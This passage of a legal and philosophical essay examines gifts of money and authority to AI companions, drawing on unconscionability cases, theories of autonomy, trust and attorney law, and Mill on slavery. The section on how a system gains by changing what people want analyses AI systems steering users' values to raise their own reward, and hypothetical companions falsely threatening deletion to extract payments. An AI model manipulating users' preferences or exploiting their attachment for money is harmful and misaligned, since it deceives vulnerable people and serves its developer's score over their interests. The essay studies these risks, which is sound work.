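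The doctrine of unconscionability fits gifts badly because a gift has no price or terms to assess. It is more useful when a company presents a gift as a purchase. Suppose an app tells a man at midnight that his companion's memory will be wiped, then sells him an "eternal memory" plan for $5,000. The no-refund clause is buried several screens down, and the plan gives him nothing that his $20 subscription doesn't already include. Both the process and the terms look unfair. But courts mostly use unconscionability to refuse enforcement, so the doctrine would help him more if he still owed the $5,000 than if he had already paid it.

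### Special disadvantage in Australia

Australian judges apply the doctrine of unconscionability directly to gifts. For a gift to be unconscionable, the giver must have been at a special disadvantage that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests. The recipient must have known of this disadvantage, or it must have been sufficiently evident to them, and they must have taken unfair advantage of it.

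Louis Diprose, a solicitor, fell in love with Carol Louth in 1981, wrote her poems and followed her from Tasmania to Adelaide. She turned down his marriage proposal and told him she did not share his feelings. In 1985 she was living cheaply in a house owned by her brother-in-law, who had remarked that she could not assume she would live there forever. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* recounts that she told Diprose she was under pressure to leave and would kill herself if she had to. He bought her the house for $58,000 and, at her insistence, put it in her name. When they fell out three years later, he asked for it back.

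In 1992 the High Court let Diprose recover his gift, by six judges to one. The trial judge had found that Louth "manufactured an atmosphere of crisis" where none really existed. Justice Deane stressed that infatuation was only part of Diprose's disadvantage. He also depended on Louth and falsely believed that she faced eviction and suicide unless he paid, a belief she had largely created.

Justice Toohey dissented. He pointed out that Diprose was a lawyer who clearly understood the consequences, that buying the house had been his idea, and that he had taken plenty of time to decide. Louth had never pretended to love him. Toohey also doubted that the evidence showed Louth had manufactured a crisis, and he saw merit in her complaint about phrases such as "utter infatuation" in the trial judge's account. An examiner could describe a man who writes poems to a chatbot in similar terms, and this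 matters because it is easier to conclude that a man could not help himself when he seems ridiculous.

The other man was Dick Johnson, a wealthy businessman of 73. According to Stark (2013), in *Are there any recent cases about unconscionable conduct and infatuation in 2013?*, he gave 45-year-old Kirsten Mackintosh $175,000 for her business and the money for a lakeside house. While recovering from heart surgery in hospital, he sent her a cheque for $436,000 with a letter signed "Eternal love". After they parted, he sued. The trial judge held that his infatuation and clouded judgement were a special disadvantage.

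Victoria's Court of Appeal disagreed in *Mackintosh v Johnson* (2013), and the gifts stood. The judges called it "a case of mere folly" and found that Johnson was infatuated with Mackintosh but not emotionally dependent on her as Diprose had been on Louth. He could easily afford the gifts, so their size did not suggest that he could no longer look after himself. The trial judge had also found that Mackintosh deceived Johnson by concealing her true feelings. The appeal judges thought this would not have been enough on its own, because it was "the stuff of ordinary human relationships".

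### Applying the two cases to a companion

Suppose the widower who gave $60,000 to Iris's company lived in Adelaide instead of Fresno. Unlike Johnson, who spent what he could spare, the widower gave away two-thirds of his savings. That makes dependence easier to infer but does not prove it.

What Iris told him would probably matter most. If Iris had falsely written that the company would delete it by Friday unless he helped, the case would closely resemble *Louth*. If it had only written that it loved him, the company could rely on *Mackintosh*. But a court might be less forgiving of a company that produces declarations of love for a million customers than of a person in an ordinary relationship. Unlike the victim in *Louth*, the widower had no person in front of him whose feelings he could try to judge. However, he knew that he was talking to software, and he may have had a more realistic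 idea of Iris's feelings than Johnson had of Mackintosh's.

The main obstacle to showing exploitation could be proving that the company knew of the digital mind's disadvantage. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost about $20 million sued a casino for exploiting his addiction. The High Court ruled against him and held that it was not enough that the casino should have known of his disadvantage. Mondaq describes a later case over a father's payments to his daughter. The claim of unconscionable conduct succeeded only for the last payment, because that was the only one for which she admitted knowing of his disadvantage.

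The widower told Iris everything, but perhaps no employee ever read it. If stored messages do not count as knowledge, a company could protect itself by making sure that nobody looks. The widower may still have an argument under *Kakavas*, because a recipient who deliberately avoids finding out is in a worse position than one who is merely careless. Knowledge gained later may also help him, since the High Court of Australia recognised in *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998) that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable, as well as obtaining it. If his son wrote to the company, enclosed the chat logs and asked for the money back, the company could no longer say that it did not know.

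## Asking whether the wish to give is the giver's own

Suppose a gift passes every legal test. At 62, Ruth, a retired surveyor in Leeds, installed an AI companion called Theo to practise her Italian. She thought of it as an appliance, and her will left everything to a hospice and her two nieces. For six years she talked to it most evenings, at first about verbs and later about what minds are. At 68 she gives £150,000, half of what she owns, to a fund that Theo's developer runs to keep old models going. Her doctor finds nothing wrong with her memory or reasoning. Nobody threatened or lied to her, she knows who controls the fund, and her own solicitor spent an hour arguing against the gift. Her nieces accept all this but object that the aunt they knew would never have wanted to make the gift.

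A court would probably uphold the gift, because judges have no general power to cancel one merely because the giver's values came from somewhere else. But Lord Eldon's question of how the intention to give arose still applies to Ruth. To decide whether her solicitor's advice freed her from Theo's influence, a judge needs some idea of what being free of it would mean.

Philosophers discuss whether a wish is a person's own under the name of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that everything people do is a response to circumstances they did not choose. It is therefore hard to say which influences undermine self-government and which are an ordinary part of it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing undermines it, but they disagree about why.

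### Four accounts of what makes a wish one's own

Harry Frankfurt's account starts from the fact that people have wishes about their wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. For Frankfurt, a wish is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the one that moves her. Ruth's wish to give easily meets this condition, because she is glad to have become someone who cares about digital minds and would be sorry to stop.

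But a hypnotist's victim could pass too, since on this account it does not matter where either wish came from. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that when people's preferences change, their preferences about those preferences often change too. At 62, Ruth would have been embarrassed to become a benefactor of software. Six years with Theo changed what she cares about and also removed the embarrassment. Testing her second-order wish against a third-order one only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt later suggested that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as feeling no "restlessness or resistance" towards them. That stops the regress, but a companion that is good at soothing people could produce that satisfaction.

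Frankfurt's test is better at detecting when a wish to give is not the giver's own. If the widower in Fresno wrote in his diary that he wished he could stop wanting to send money to Iris's company, he disowned that desire himself, and an assessor doesn't need a theory of how it arose.

John Christman started from Frankfurt's kind of theory and added the person's history to it, as Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default*. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The first is that the person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

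For Ruth, the answer may depend on how much of the history she considers at once. She might never have objected if someone had shown her each month's conversations as the month ended, because each month changed her only slightly, but she might have deleted the app if she had seen all six years in advance. Christman's conditions do not obviously settle which of these reactions counts. He also concedes, in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, that an account like his seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

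Alfred Mele's own view is stricter about how values are acquired. In a well-known example from 1995, a university dean envies the output of Ann, a tireless philosopher, and has brainwashers give Ann's easygoing colleague Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and, on reflection, endorses the devotion. Mele still thinks only Ann's values are her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to judge and control what she values.

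Theo influenced Ruth gradually, and much of that influence went through her judgement. It gave her arguments, and she disputed some and accepted others. But suppose Theo also became a little warmer each of the several thousand times she spoke kindly of machines. She never noticed this, so she never evaluated it. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that warmth can change beliefs about AI consciousness without an argument. On Mele's view, Ruth's conversion is her own to the extent that it came from arguments, but it is doubtful whether the part that came from warmth is hers. In nearly all real cases, both arguments and warmth will have influenced the giver.

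Relational accounts put less weight on the wish and more on what the relationship did to the person. Some philosophers hold that people cannot form their own point of view without enough self-respect and self-trust, and that other people can stop them from developing either. Six years of talking with Theo may have made Ruth better at thinking for herself if it treated her objections as interesting, but if it sulked whenever she disagreed, she may have learned to distrust her own doubts. Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a wife who was brought up to want to be obedient, and who hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't. Frankfurt's theory seems to favour the wish to be obedient, but Friedman thinks her hatred of washing the dishes may be more truly hers. Similarly, if Ruth sometimes longs to spend the money on a month in Rome and then scolds herself for being selfish towards Theo,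 an examiner should take the longing seriously.

Stronger relational accounts deny that anyone living under another's control is autonomous, even if she chose that life freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) warns that such accounts may reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. A court should avoid them for that reason, because a judge who thinks no self-respecting woman would spend her evenings with a chatbot could use such an account to strike down any gift like Ruth's.

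### Making do with what is available

Ruth's nieces might suggest instead that she came to value Theo so highly because human company had become hard to get. They moved abroad when she was 63, and her oldest friend died the next year.

The social theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who stops wanting some grapes, and decides they are sour, because he can't reach them. Elster thought such preferences were not autonomous. He contrasted them with character planning, in which someone knows that her options are limited and deliberately learns to like what is left. A woman is planning in this sense if she tells herself at 64 that she will see fewer people now and had better find things to enjoy alone.

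Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a principled line between the two. Elster described adaptation as unconscious, for instance, but hunger and sleepiness also arise unconsciously, and nobody thinks a wish for supper is inauthentic. Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences have *covert* explanations, ones the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he saw that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. The planner knows why her tastes changed and still has them. In a later chapter, *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn treats the lack of a covert explanation as the test of whether any preference is authentic.

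Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed in this way. The reply has some appeal, since the fox is more content once he stops craving the grapes. It is less reassuring when someone else supplies the covert influence and receives £150,000 as a result. Colburn's idea has a practical advantage over its rivals because an examiner can test it. If Ruth's wish depends on her not knowing how it arose, telling her should weaken it.

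Loneliness may explain why Ruth talked to Theo but not why she gave. Many people take up a cause after a bereavement, and we don't usually dismiss a widow's years of work for a hospice as sour grapes.

### How a system can gain by changing what people want

Theo could have changed Ruth's values without anyone at its developer intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how the innocent-looking goal of keeping a user satisfied can create an incentive to change what the user values.

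Engineers usually treat a person's preferences as fixed and train the system to score well by them. Carroll and colleagues let the preferences change, and let the system's actions change them. If the person rates each period by the values she holds at the time, the system's total over two periods is:

R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the system's actions in each period, θ₁ and θ₂ are the person's values in each, and R is the rating she gives. The problem is that the system's first action, a₁, can affect the person's later values, θ₂.

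Suppose Ruth rates Theo out of 10 each month. She wants help planning visits to her nieces, which Theo does fairly well. Theo could instead spend the first month steering her towards an interest in its inner life. She would find that tedious at first, but afterwards she would want something Theo can supply endlessly.

| What Theo does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the visits in both months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
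| Steers her, then satisfies the new interest | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| The same steering, if she kept rating by her original values | 4 | 3 | 7 |

A system trained to maximise the total will steer, because it loses 2 points in the first month but gains 3 in the second. Over a year, the advantage of steering grows from 1 point to 31, since the total is 4 + (11 × 9) = 103 with steering and 12 × 6 = 72 without it. Ruth has nevertheless done much worse by the values she started with.

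Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It gains 100 points each time after that, so it is ahead from the third showing onwards. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can have only two sets of values and cannot go back to the first. If the new values allow a higher average score than the old ones ever could, changing the person is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead.

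Making the system short-sighted does not reliably help. It would help in the table's example, because 6 is higher than 4 in the first month. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

The obvious remedy is to choose whose ratings should count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. Counting only the person's final verdict leaves the system free to influence her, since the tedious first month is no longer held against it. If only her initial values count, she can become trapped in them. One cautious rule permits a policy only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and in several of their examples the only policy that passes is to do nothing. They conclude that all eight either encourage influence people would not want or are too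 cautious to be useful.

Courts face a similar choice when they ask which of Ruth's selves should decide. Pettigrew favours a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves want. Suppose Ruth at 62 would have rated the gift to Theo's fund 2 and a gift to the hospice 8, while Ruth at 68 rates the fund 9 and the hospice 4. With equal weights, the hospice wins 6 to 5.5. If the present Ruth gets 60% of the weight, the fund wins 6.2 to 5.6. Pettigrew treats the choice of weights as an open question. The law gives the present giver all the weight, which is crude but at least lets people change their minds.

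More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose instead to cap a system's influence on people's preferences, which they regard as unavoidable and often good. They measure this influence as the distance between the values people would be expected to have with the system and those they would be expected to have under some baseline, such as no system at all. One cap limits the change at each step, to prevent sudden shifts, and another limits the total over time, to prevent small changes from adding up to a large one. They do not say how high the caps should be, and they admit that the right baseline varies. For a tutoring program, it might be a human tutor.

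A developer could estimate this distance across many users by testing different versions, but a court cannot estimate it for Ruth, because nobody can observe what she would be like if she had never met Theo. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system should not make people more mistaken about the facts their preferences depend on, and this limit is easier to apply to one person. An examiner can check whether six years with Theo left Ruth better or worse informed about AI.

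The arithmetic shows only that a motive can exist. Theo's developer may have scored single replies for accuracy and never looked at what users did in later months. The examiner should ask what the developer measured, over how long, and whether payments counted. Flattery can make the answer harder to find. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that it may help a badly aligned system hide its misalignment.

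### Parents, lovers and churches

One could reply that nobody chooses their values without outside influence. Suppose a mother takes her daughter to Mass every Sunday from the age of three, and sixty years later the daughter leaves the parish her house. No one would say that the wish was really her mother's, yet the mother began before the child could argue, and decided whom she met and which books were in the house. Ruth was 62 and had had a profession, and she had other sources of information and a sceptical solicitor. On Mele's account, Ruth's wish seems to have a better history than the daughter's.

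People also take up causes from their spouses. Pettigrew discusses someone who prefers a childless life but knows that, after adopting, they would prefer being a parent. They could foresee this change in their deepest values, but few people would call the resulting love for the child inauthentic. Some philosophers, called incompatibilists, hold that no wish is truly a person's own if factors outside their control fully determine it. If every wish is determined in this way, then on their view neither the gift to the parish nor the gift to Theo's fund came from a wish that was truly the giver's own, so their view doesn't distinguish the two gifts.

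Those who think AI raises a special worry have several replies. One is that a company can shape millions of people in the same direction, while a mother shapes only a few children. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw and shifted the emotions they expressed. Influence on this scale is a good reason for regulators to take an interest, but Ruth's wish is no less her own because a stranger has the same one. Scale matters to her case mainly as evidence of where the wish came from. If hundreds of Theo's users with little else in common developed the same wish in the same year, Theo's design probably contributed to it.

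Another reply is **one-sided knowledge**. Theo knows Ruth's fears and which arguments work on her, while she knows almost nothing about how it was built. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. A mother also knows a three-year-old far better than the child knows her, but children grow up, work out what their parents wanted, and often rebel. Ruth cannot do the same unless the developer tells her what it wanted. This reply is therefore stronger when the developer refuses to explain its aims.

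A third reply concerns **optimisation towards a goal**. Parents and churches have goals too, and missionaries train for years. But a missionary who wins converts by frightening lonely people may feel ashamed and stop, whereas a training process keeps whatever raises the score. This is the carelessness that Klenk objects to. It seems a real difference, though much depends on what the score measures. A language tutor optimised to teach Italian deliberately changes its pupils, but they pay for that change. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, gives a roughly correct standard. Influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal, but becomes a problem when the designer's objectives displace what the user would want on reflection.

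The **shaper's gain** matters most for gifts. If Theo's developer profits from Ruth's new values, there is an explanation of why she holds them that doesn't depend on whether they are good. The same is true of churches. Miss Allcard's sisterhood also gained from her devotion, and courts were suspicious of it for that reason, so treating the developer the same way is hardly a prejudice against machines. But gain doesn't prove anything by itself. Parents who raise their children to be dutiful may benefit in old age, and we do not usually think the children's care for them is fake.

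The objection therefore shows that an AI's help in forming Ruth's wish is not enough reason to dismiss it. But the objection fails if a company trained Theo to raise money, Theo did so by means Ruth could not see, and the company received the money. If she had instead given the £150,000 to a charity with no link to the company, there would be little reason to treat her differently from any other convert.

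### Designs that evoke too much or too little concern

Ruth's feelings towards Theo depend partly on how its designers made it look and sound. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes that designers build AI systems to evoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' actual capacities and moral status.

A design can make people care too much or too little about a digital mind. The first happens if a simple tool has a sweet face and a trembling voice that make people care about it as they would about a child. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a parent who feels drawn to buy luxury features for a chatbot with money their children need for emergency dental care. People may care too little if a being with a rich inner life can communicate only through a bland text box. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine one that longs to live but can only ask the user to confirm that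 deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Many people who could never harm a pleading child might press Y to confirm, even after being told that it was a person. A design can also evoke the wrong kind of feeling, as when a miserable assistant always sounds cheerful.

For gifts, overshooting leads people to give money to something that may not need it, and undershooting prevents gifts that people would have made if they had understood. Designers can do either in many ways. For instance, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* reviews studies which found that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot in a moral dilemma if it was described as having emotions.

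The policy is hard to apply because nobody knows what Theo's moral status is. Freire and colleagues object that it presupposes someone can assess this with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo answer that the design should then reflect the uncertainty. When asked about its feelings, a companion could explain why experts disagree, and it could have more or fewer expressive features depending on how likely it is to matter morally. They would rather users felt properly unsure than confidently gave every chatbot the status of, say, a hamster. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that developers avoid creating systems of unclear status, but Theo already exists, so that advice can't help Ruth.

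A written disclaimer may not change how a user feels about a machine. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a machine with an expressive face and a label reading "I am not sentient". The user may believe the label and still feel that the machine suffers. If Ruth's belief and her feelings conflicted in this way, an examiner would want to know which she acted on.

They are wary of paternalism too. Adults may smoke cigars, and they suggest that adults should perhaps also be free to buy emotionally misleading companions if the labels are clear, though children should not be. They also discuss whether designers may protect users from harm by deliberately making a system seem to matter less than it does, and note that this is arguably a kind of deception. If Theo's designers had made it deny any possibility of feeling, just to be safe, Ruth might have kept money she would have wanted to give.

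### Three things to ask about the giver's wish

None of the four accounts gives a verdict that a court could simply adopt, but together they suggest some questions for an examiner.

**Would Ruth endorse the history if she saw it?** Someone with no stake in the gift can show her a fair sample of the logs, including the dull ones, and explain what the developer rewarded. Suppose she learns that Theo grew warmer when she talked about digital minds because such talk made sessions longer, and long sessions raised its score. If she says the arguments were good anyway and can repeat the best of them, that would be strong evidence that the wish is hers. If she refuses to look, or no longer wants to give, Colburn's worry about covert influence was probably justified. Even if she approves of the history, Theo helped form the values she is judging it by, so her approval deserves more weight if she can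 also name something in it she dislikes.

**Did the wish, or something like it, exist before the AI?** Old wills, bank statements and letters are useful because Theo could not have influenced them. The examiner should look for the values behind the wish as well as the wish itself. Pettigrew describes a person who prefers rollercoasters at 20 and vintage steam trains at 90, but at both ages wants whatever gives the most physical pleasure. If Ruth gave to a campaign against animal experiments for thirty years, her concern for digital minds may be the same value applied to something new. If nothing in her past resembles the wish, the examiner should look more closely at how it arose, while recognizing that people can genuinely change their values at 62.

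**Does the wish survive time apart from the AI?** Ruth could spend a couple of months away from Theo and its developer's messages before saying what she wants. The effect of one persuasive conversation may wear off within months, but nobody has measured how long values shaped by six years of conversation last. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think that breaks help. In its model, people who cut back on a recommender system when their opinions drift too far from where they began do better, under some conditions, than people who never cut back, even counting the content they miss.

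A wish that survives is very probably settled, but one that fades is harder to interpret. A churchgoer who moves to a town without a church may lose her faith within a year, which would not prove that she never really held it. The examiner should also allow for grief, because in the first week Ruth may want to give everything to get Theo back, or may be too angry to give anything.

If Ruth has died, nobody can show her the logs or ask her to take a break. Some of the questions may be answerable from her drafts, her letters and what she told her solicitor, but others will stay open. A gift that has passed the legal tests should not fail because of those open questions, since it is rarely possible to prove after someone's death that their values were their own.

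## Gifts of authority

When Ruth gave £150,000 to the fund run by Theo's developer, she knew the sum and could work out what she had left. Suppose that at 70 she also wants Theo to run her finances, and to choose her medical treatment if she ever can't do so herself. This gift is harder to consent to, though it may look smaller because nothing leaves her account on the day she signs.

For one thing, she doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Authority covers choices nobody has listed yet, such as whether to sell her house in 2034 or put her on a ventilator. She can agree to those only by trusting Theo's judgment.

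Authority also lasts beyond the day it is given. A court looks at the giver's state of mind on that day, as it would for a gift of money, but it may also need to know whether she still agreed years later, when Theo made the decision in dispute.

A gift of authority can weaken the giver's ability to object. Whoever runs her accounts sees the statements first and can choose what to tell her. If she tries to take the authority back, that person may be the main witness on whether she still has the capacity to do so.

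### Which roles an AI can hold

A power of attorney authorises someone to act for the giver, who may limit it to money and property. A health-care proxy makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them. No AI system can hold either kind of authority in England or under the uniform acts that many American states have adopted.

| Role | Can an AI hold it? | Closest workaround |
|---|---|---|
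| Attorney for money and property | No. England requires an adult or a trust corporation, and many American states also accept ordinary companies | Appoint a person who consults the AI, or a company that uses it |
| Health-care proxy | No. The proxy must be a human being | Appoint a person and ask them to consult the AI |
| Trustee | No, because an AI is not a legal person | Make a company the trustee and have its manager follow the AI |
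| Standing permission to spend | Yes, in practice, as the user's tool | None needed |

Ruth could appoint her niece as attorney and write that she would like her niece to consult Theo before any large decision. An instruction always to obey Theo would probably fail, because an English attorney has to act in the giver's best interests and can't simply pass that judgement to someone else. Attorneys also have very limited power to make gifts, so if Theo advised sending another £50,000 to its developer's fund, the niece would almost certainly need permission from the Court of Protection.

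Ruth might instead put her savings into a trust for her own benefit. Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* that English trustees may use AI for operational work such as keeping records, but can't delegate their discretion to it, because the law assumes that whoever exercises discretion is a legal person who can answer for it. He rejects Anselmo Reyes's suggestion that an AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it.

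Brown also thinks the work itself needs human judgement. In one of his examples, a man was entitled to 46/80 of the shares in a company that owned a Torquay hotel. Those shares carried control, so they were worth more than 46/80 of the company's value, and the court had all the shares sold to keep the division fair. Brown thinks current AI can't make such decisions. That seems doubtful, since the extra value of a controlling stake is standard finance and a good model would probably notice it. His point about accountability is stronger, because Ruth would need somebody to sue if Theo lost her savings.

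American lawyers have looked for ways around the rule. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes an AI trained on the giver's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. He mentions Joseph Pulitzer, who told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*. When it began losing money after his death, trustees and judges had to guess what he would have wanted. If they had had an AI trained on his papers, they could have asked it. Since the AI can't be the trustee, Murphy suggests a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires its human manager to follow the AI's directions. In a milder version, the AI only advises a human trustee.

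Murphy regards the human manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors. But a manager who has to follow the AI offers little protection, and if the manager may overrule it, the giver has in effect given her authority to the manager. An examiner should find out which arrangement the giver thought she was agreeing to when she signed.

Permission to spend is much easier to give. Ruth could let Theo use her bank card this evening, without a witness or anyone checking that she understands. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that software makes for a person who never reviewed them. The law therefore has its strictest requirements for roles an AI can't hold, and almost none for the one it can. An ordinary agent's authority usually ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, but software won't stop for that reason unless someone tells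 it to. Theo might go on renewing subscriptions and making donations for years after Ruth had stopped understanding her statements.

### The certificate provider

English law has a test of whether someone gave authority voluntarily. A lasting power of attorney, which continues after the giver loses capacity, is valid only if an independent person called a certificate provider signs it. The provider must believe that the giver understands the document's purpose and the scope of the authority, that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make her sign, and that nothing else prevents her from creating the power. The provider must either have known her for at least two years or have relevant professional skills, as a doctor or solicitor would. Her relatives, the attorney and the attorney's employees can't be the provider.

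In *TA v Public Guardian* (2023), the Court of Protection held that the certificate provider must actually have formed the opinion, and that a signature alone is not enough. Forming it normally takes a conversation with the giver, preferably in private. For someone like Ruth, the conversation would be private only if Theo was not listening from the phone in her handbag. A good certificate provider might ask her whose idea the document was, what the attorney will be able to do that they can't now, and what she would do if she disagreed with them.

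This check has an advantage over most tests in a lawsuit because it happens while the giver is alive and before anyone has used the authority. It also assesses pressure separately from understanding, so a sharp-witted woman whose son is bullying her should fail it.

It has weaknesses too. One conversation is more likely to reveal a threat than to reveal the effects of six years of evening chats, and a friend who has known the giver for two years may never have heard of Theo. A certificate provider who finds AI companions ridiculous might refuse to sign for someone who fully understands. The giver can then ask somebody else, which protects her from prejudice but also lets someone determined to influence her keep looking for a provider willing to sign.

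### A companion as health-care proxy

In *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law*, Huntington (2026) asks whether people can designate an AI companion as their health-care proxy. She poses the question to start a debate among lawmakers and scholars. The Hastings Center Report essay *The Roboagents Are Coming!* calls such proxies "roboagents" and asks for legal clarity about their status.

The law student Kaarthika Thakker makes the case for allowing gifts of authority. When a patient has left no instructions, the law often lets a spouse decide because it presumes that the spouse is closest to the patient and knows what they would want. But some users tell their AI companions everything, including things they would not burden a spouse with. Thakker asks why knowing the patient would qualify a spouse to decide but not a companion.

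Human proxies also make mistakes. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite a review in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives do no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with that review. Many relatives also feel stress and guilt about the decisions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that often no option is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. A companion may have heard the patient talk about such things for years.

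However, nobody seems to have tested companions against husbands on the same questions. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for a related idea, an AI trained on a patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment they would choose. If those records contain relevant evidence, people can read it themselves. If they don't, the AI will still produce a plausible answer, but it won't be based on the patient's values. If Ruth once told Theo that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her niece can search the logs for it. If she never discussed the subject, Theo would be guessing what she wanted.

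The dilemma is less severe for a companion with six years of logs. No one could read them all in an emergency, and the best evidence may be scattered through remarks about her mother's last illness. Theo could be very useful for finding those passages, which is a reason to consult it but not necessarily to let it decide.

Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, that a prediction carries less moral weight than a deliberate choice. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that a patient who writes down her instructions in advance is making a decision as well as leaving evidence of her preferences. This objection applies to human proxies as well as to the companion. Theo's view about the ventilator would be a prediction, but Ruth would have made a deliberate choice to appoint Theo. If she appointed her niece instead, the niece would often be predicting too,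 and the law would still respect the appointment.

There are better reasons for caution. If Ruth appoints Theo at 70, the developer may replace the model behind Theo several times in the next five years, and Ruth may no longer be well enough to judge the new one. Her niece would be much the same person after five years, and doctors can question her and a court can remove her. The developer also has a financial interest in Ruth living longer as a subscriber, or in her dying sooner if she has left it money in her will. Heirs can have the same conflict, and the law generally lets them serve.

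For most people, appointing a human who consults the companion would achieve nearly everything they want. It helps least when someone chose a companion because she has no friends left and does not want her estranged brother to decide. Refusing her choice may leave the decision to the brother or to a doctor who has never met her.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

A person might also want to give an AI authority that she can never take back, perhaps because she trusts its judgement more than her own. John Stuart Mill discussed an extreme case of giving up authority permanently in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally leave people's voluntary choices about their own lives alone, but he agreed with the courts that a contract to sell oneself as a slave should be void.

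Mill argued that we respect a person's choices out of regard for his liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that he finds it at least endurable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. His staying is also no longer evidence that he finds his situation endurable, because he can't leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom does not require that anyone be "free not to be free".

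He added that people should perhaps always have some liberty to withdraw from an engagement, unless it is about money. On this view, Ruth may not be able to get her £150,000 back, but she should always be able to withdraw her permission for Theo to run her life.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the slavery contract objectionable. C. L. Ten objects that nobody can revoke it, a reading that Pérez Salazar (2021) calls very plausible in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*. If the slave could leave at set intervals, the contract would be much like others that limit people's freedom. Ten would not stop a person from living as someone's slave for life, but he would have the courts refuse to enforce the contract. Mill seems to have been stricter. In 1871 he wrote that contracts binding Chinese labourers to particular employers were a form of slavery, although those contracts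 ran for a fixed term.

Gerald Dworkin drew a broader principle from the passage, that the state may restrict people's choices to preserve a wider range of freedom for them later. He thought this would also justify seat-belt laws. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, objects that this principle treats freedom and autonomy as the same thing. Stopping Ruth from appointing Theo might leave her with more options at 75, but it would take away a decision that belonged to her. Joel Feinberg's more modest position, as Arneson summarises it, is that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or may step in temporarily to find out whether it is. A certificate provider's conversation does the second with very little burden.

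*A liberal argument for slavery* holds that people can waive their right not to be enslaved, so liberals ought to permit voluntary slavery contracts even if the consequences are bad. Ellerman (2024) replies that even voluntary consent can't justify an institution that treats a person as a non-person. He compares slavery with the old marriage contract, under which a wife's legal personality was absorbed into her husband's.

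In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) distinguishes making a particular choice autonomously from ruling one's own life. A patient who lets her doctor decide on her treatment gives up some choices, but she may direct her life better as a result. Someone who sells herself into slavery gives up the right to direct her life at all. Sneddon thinks the law may limit people's autonomy over particular choices to protect their autonomy over their lives.

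### Whether the argument reaches an AI

Sneddon's distinction explains why very broad delegation can be harmless. If Ruth hates paperwork and lets Theo handle everything from her tax return to her groceries so that she can paint, she is still running her own life. The comparison with slavery is also exaggerated in her case, because Theo can't make her work or stop her from leaving the house.

Mill's argument does not count against an ordinary lasting power of attorney, which the giver can revoke while she has capacity. Once she loses capacity she can't revoke it, but that is because of her illness, and someone would have to decide for her anyway.

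His argument does apply if she tries to make the arrangement permanent while she is well. She might put everything she owns into a trust she can't revoke, whose manager must follow Theo's instructions, and tell Theo to ignore any later objection from her. Ten's approach suggests that a court could refuse to enforce the part that stops her from leaving, without having to undo every payment Theo had already made.

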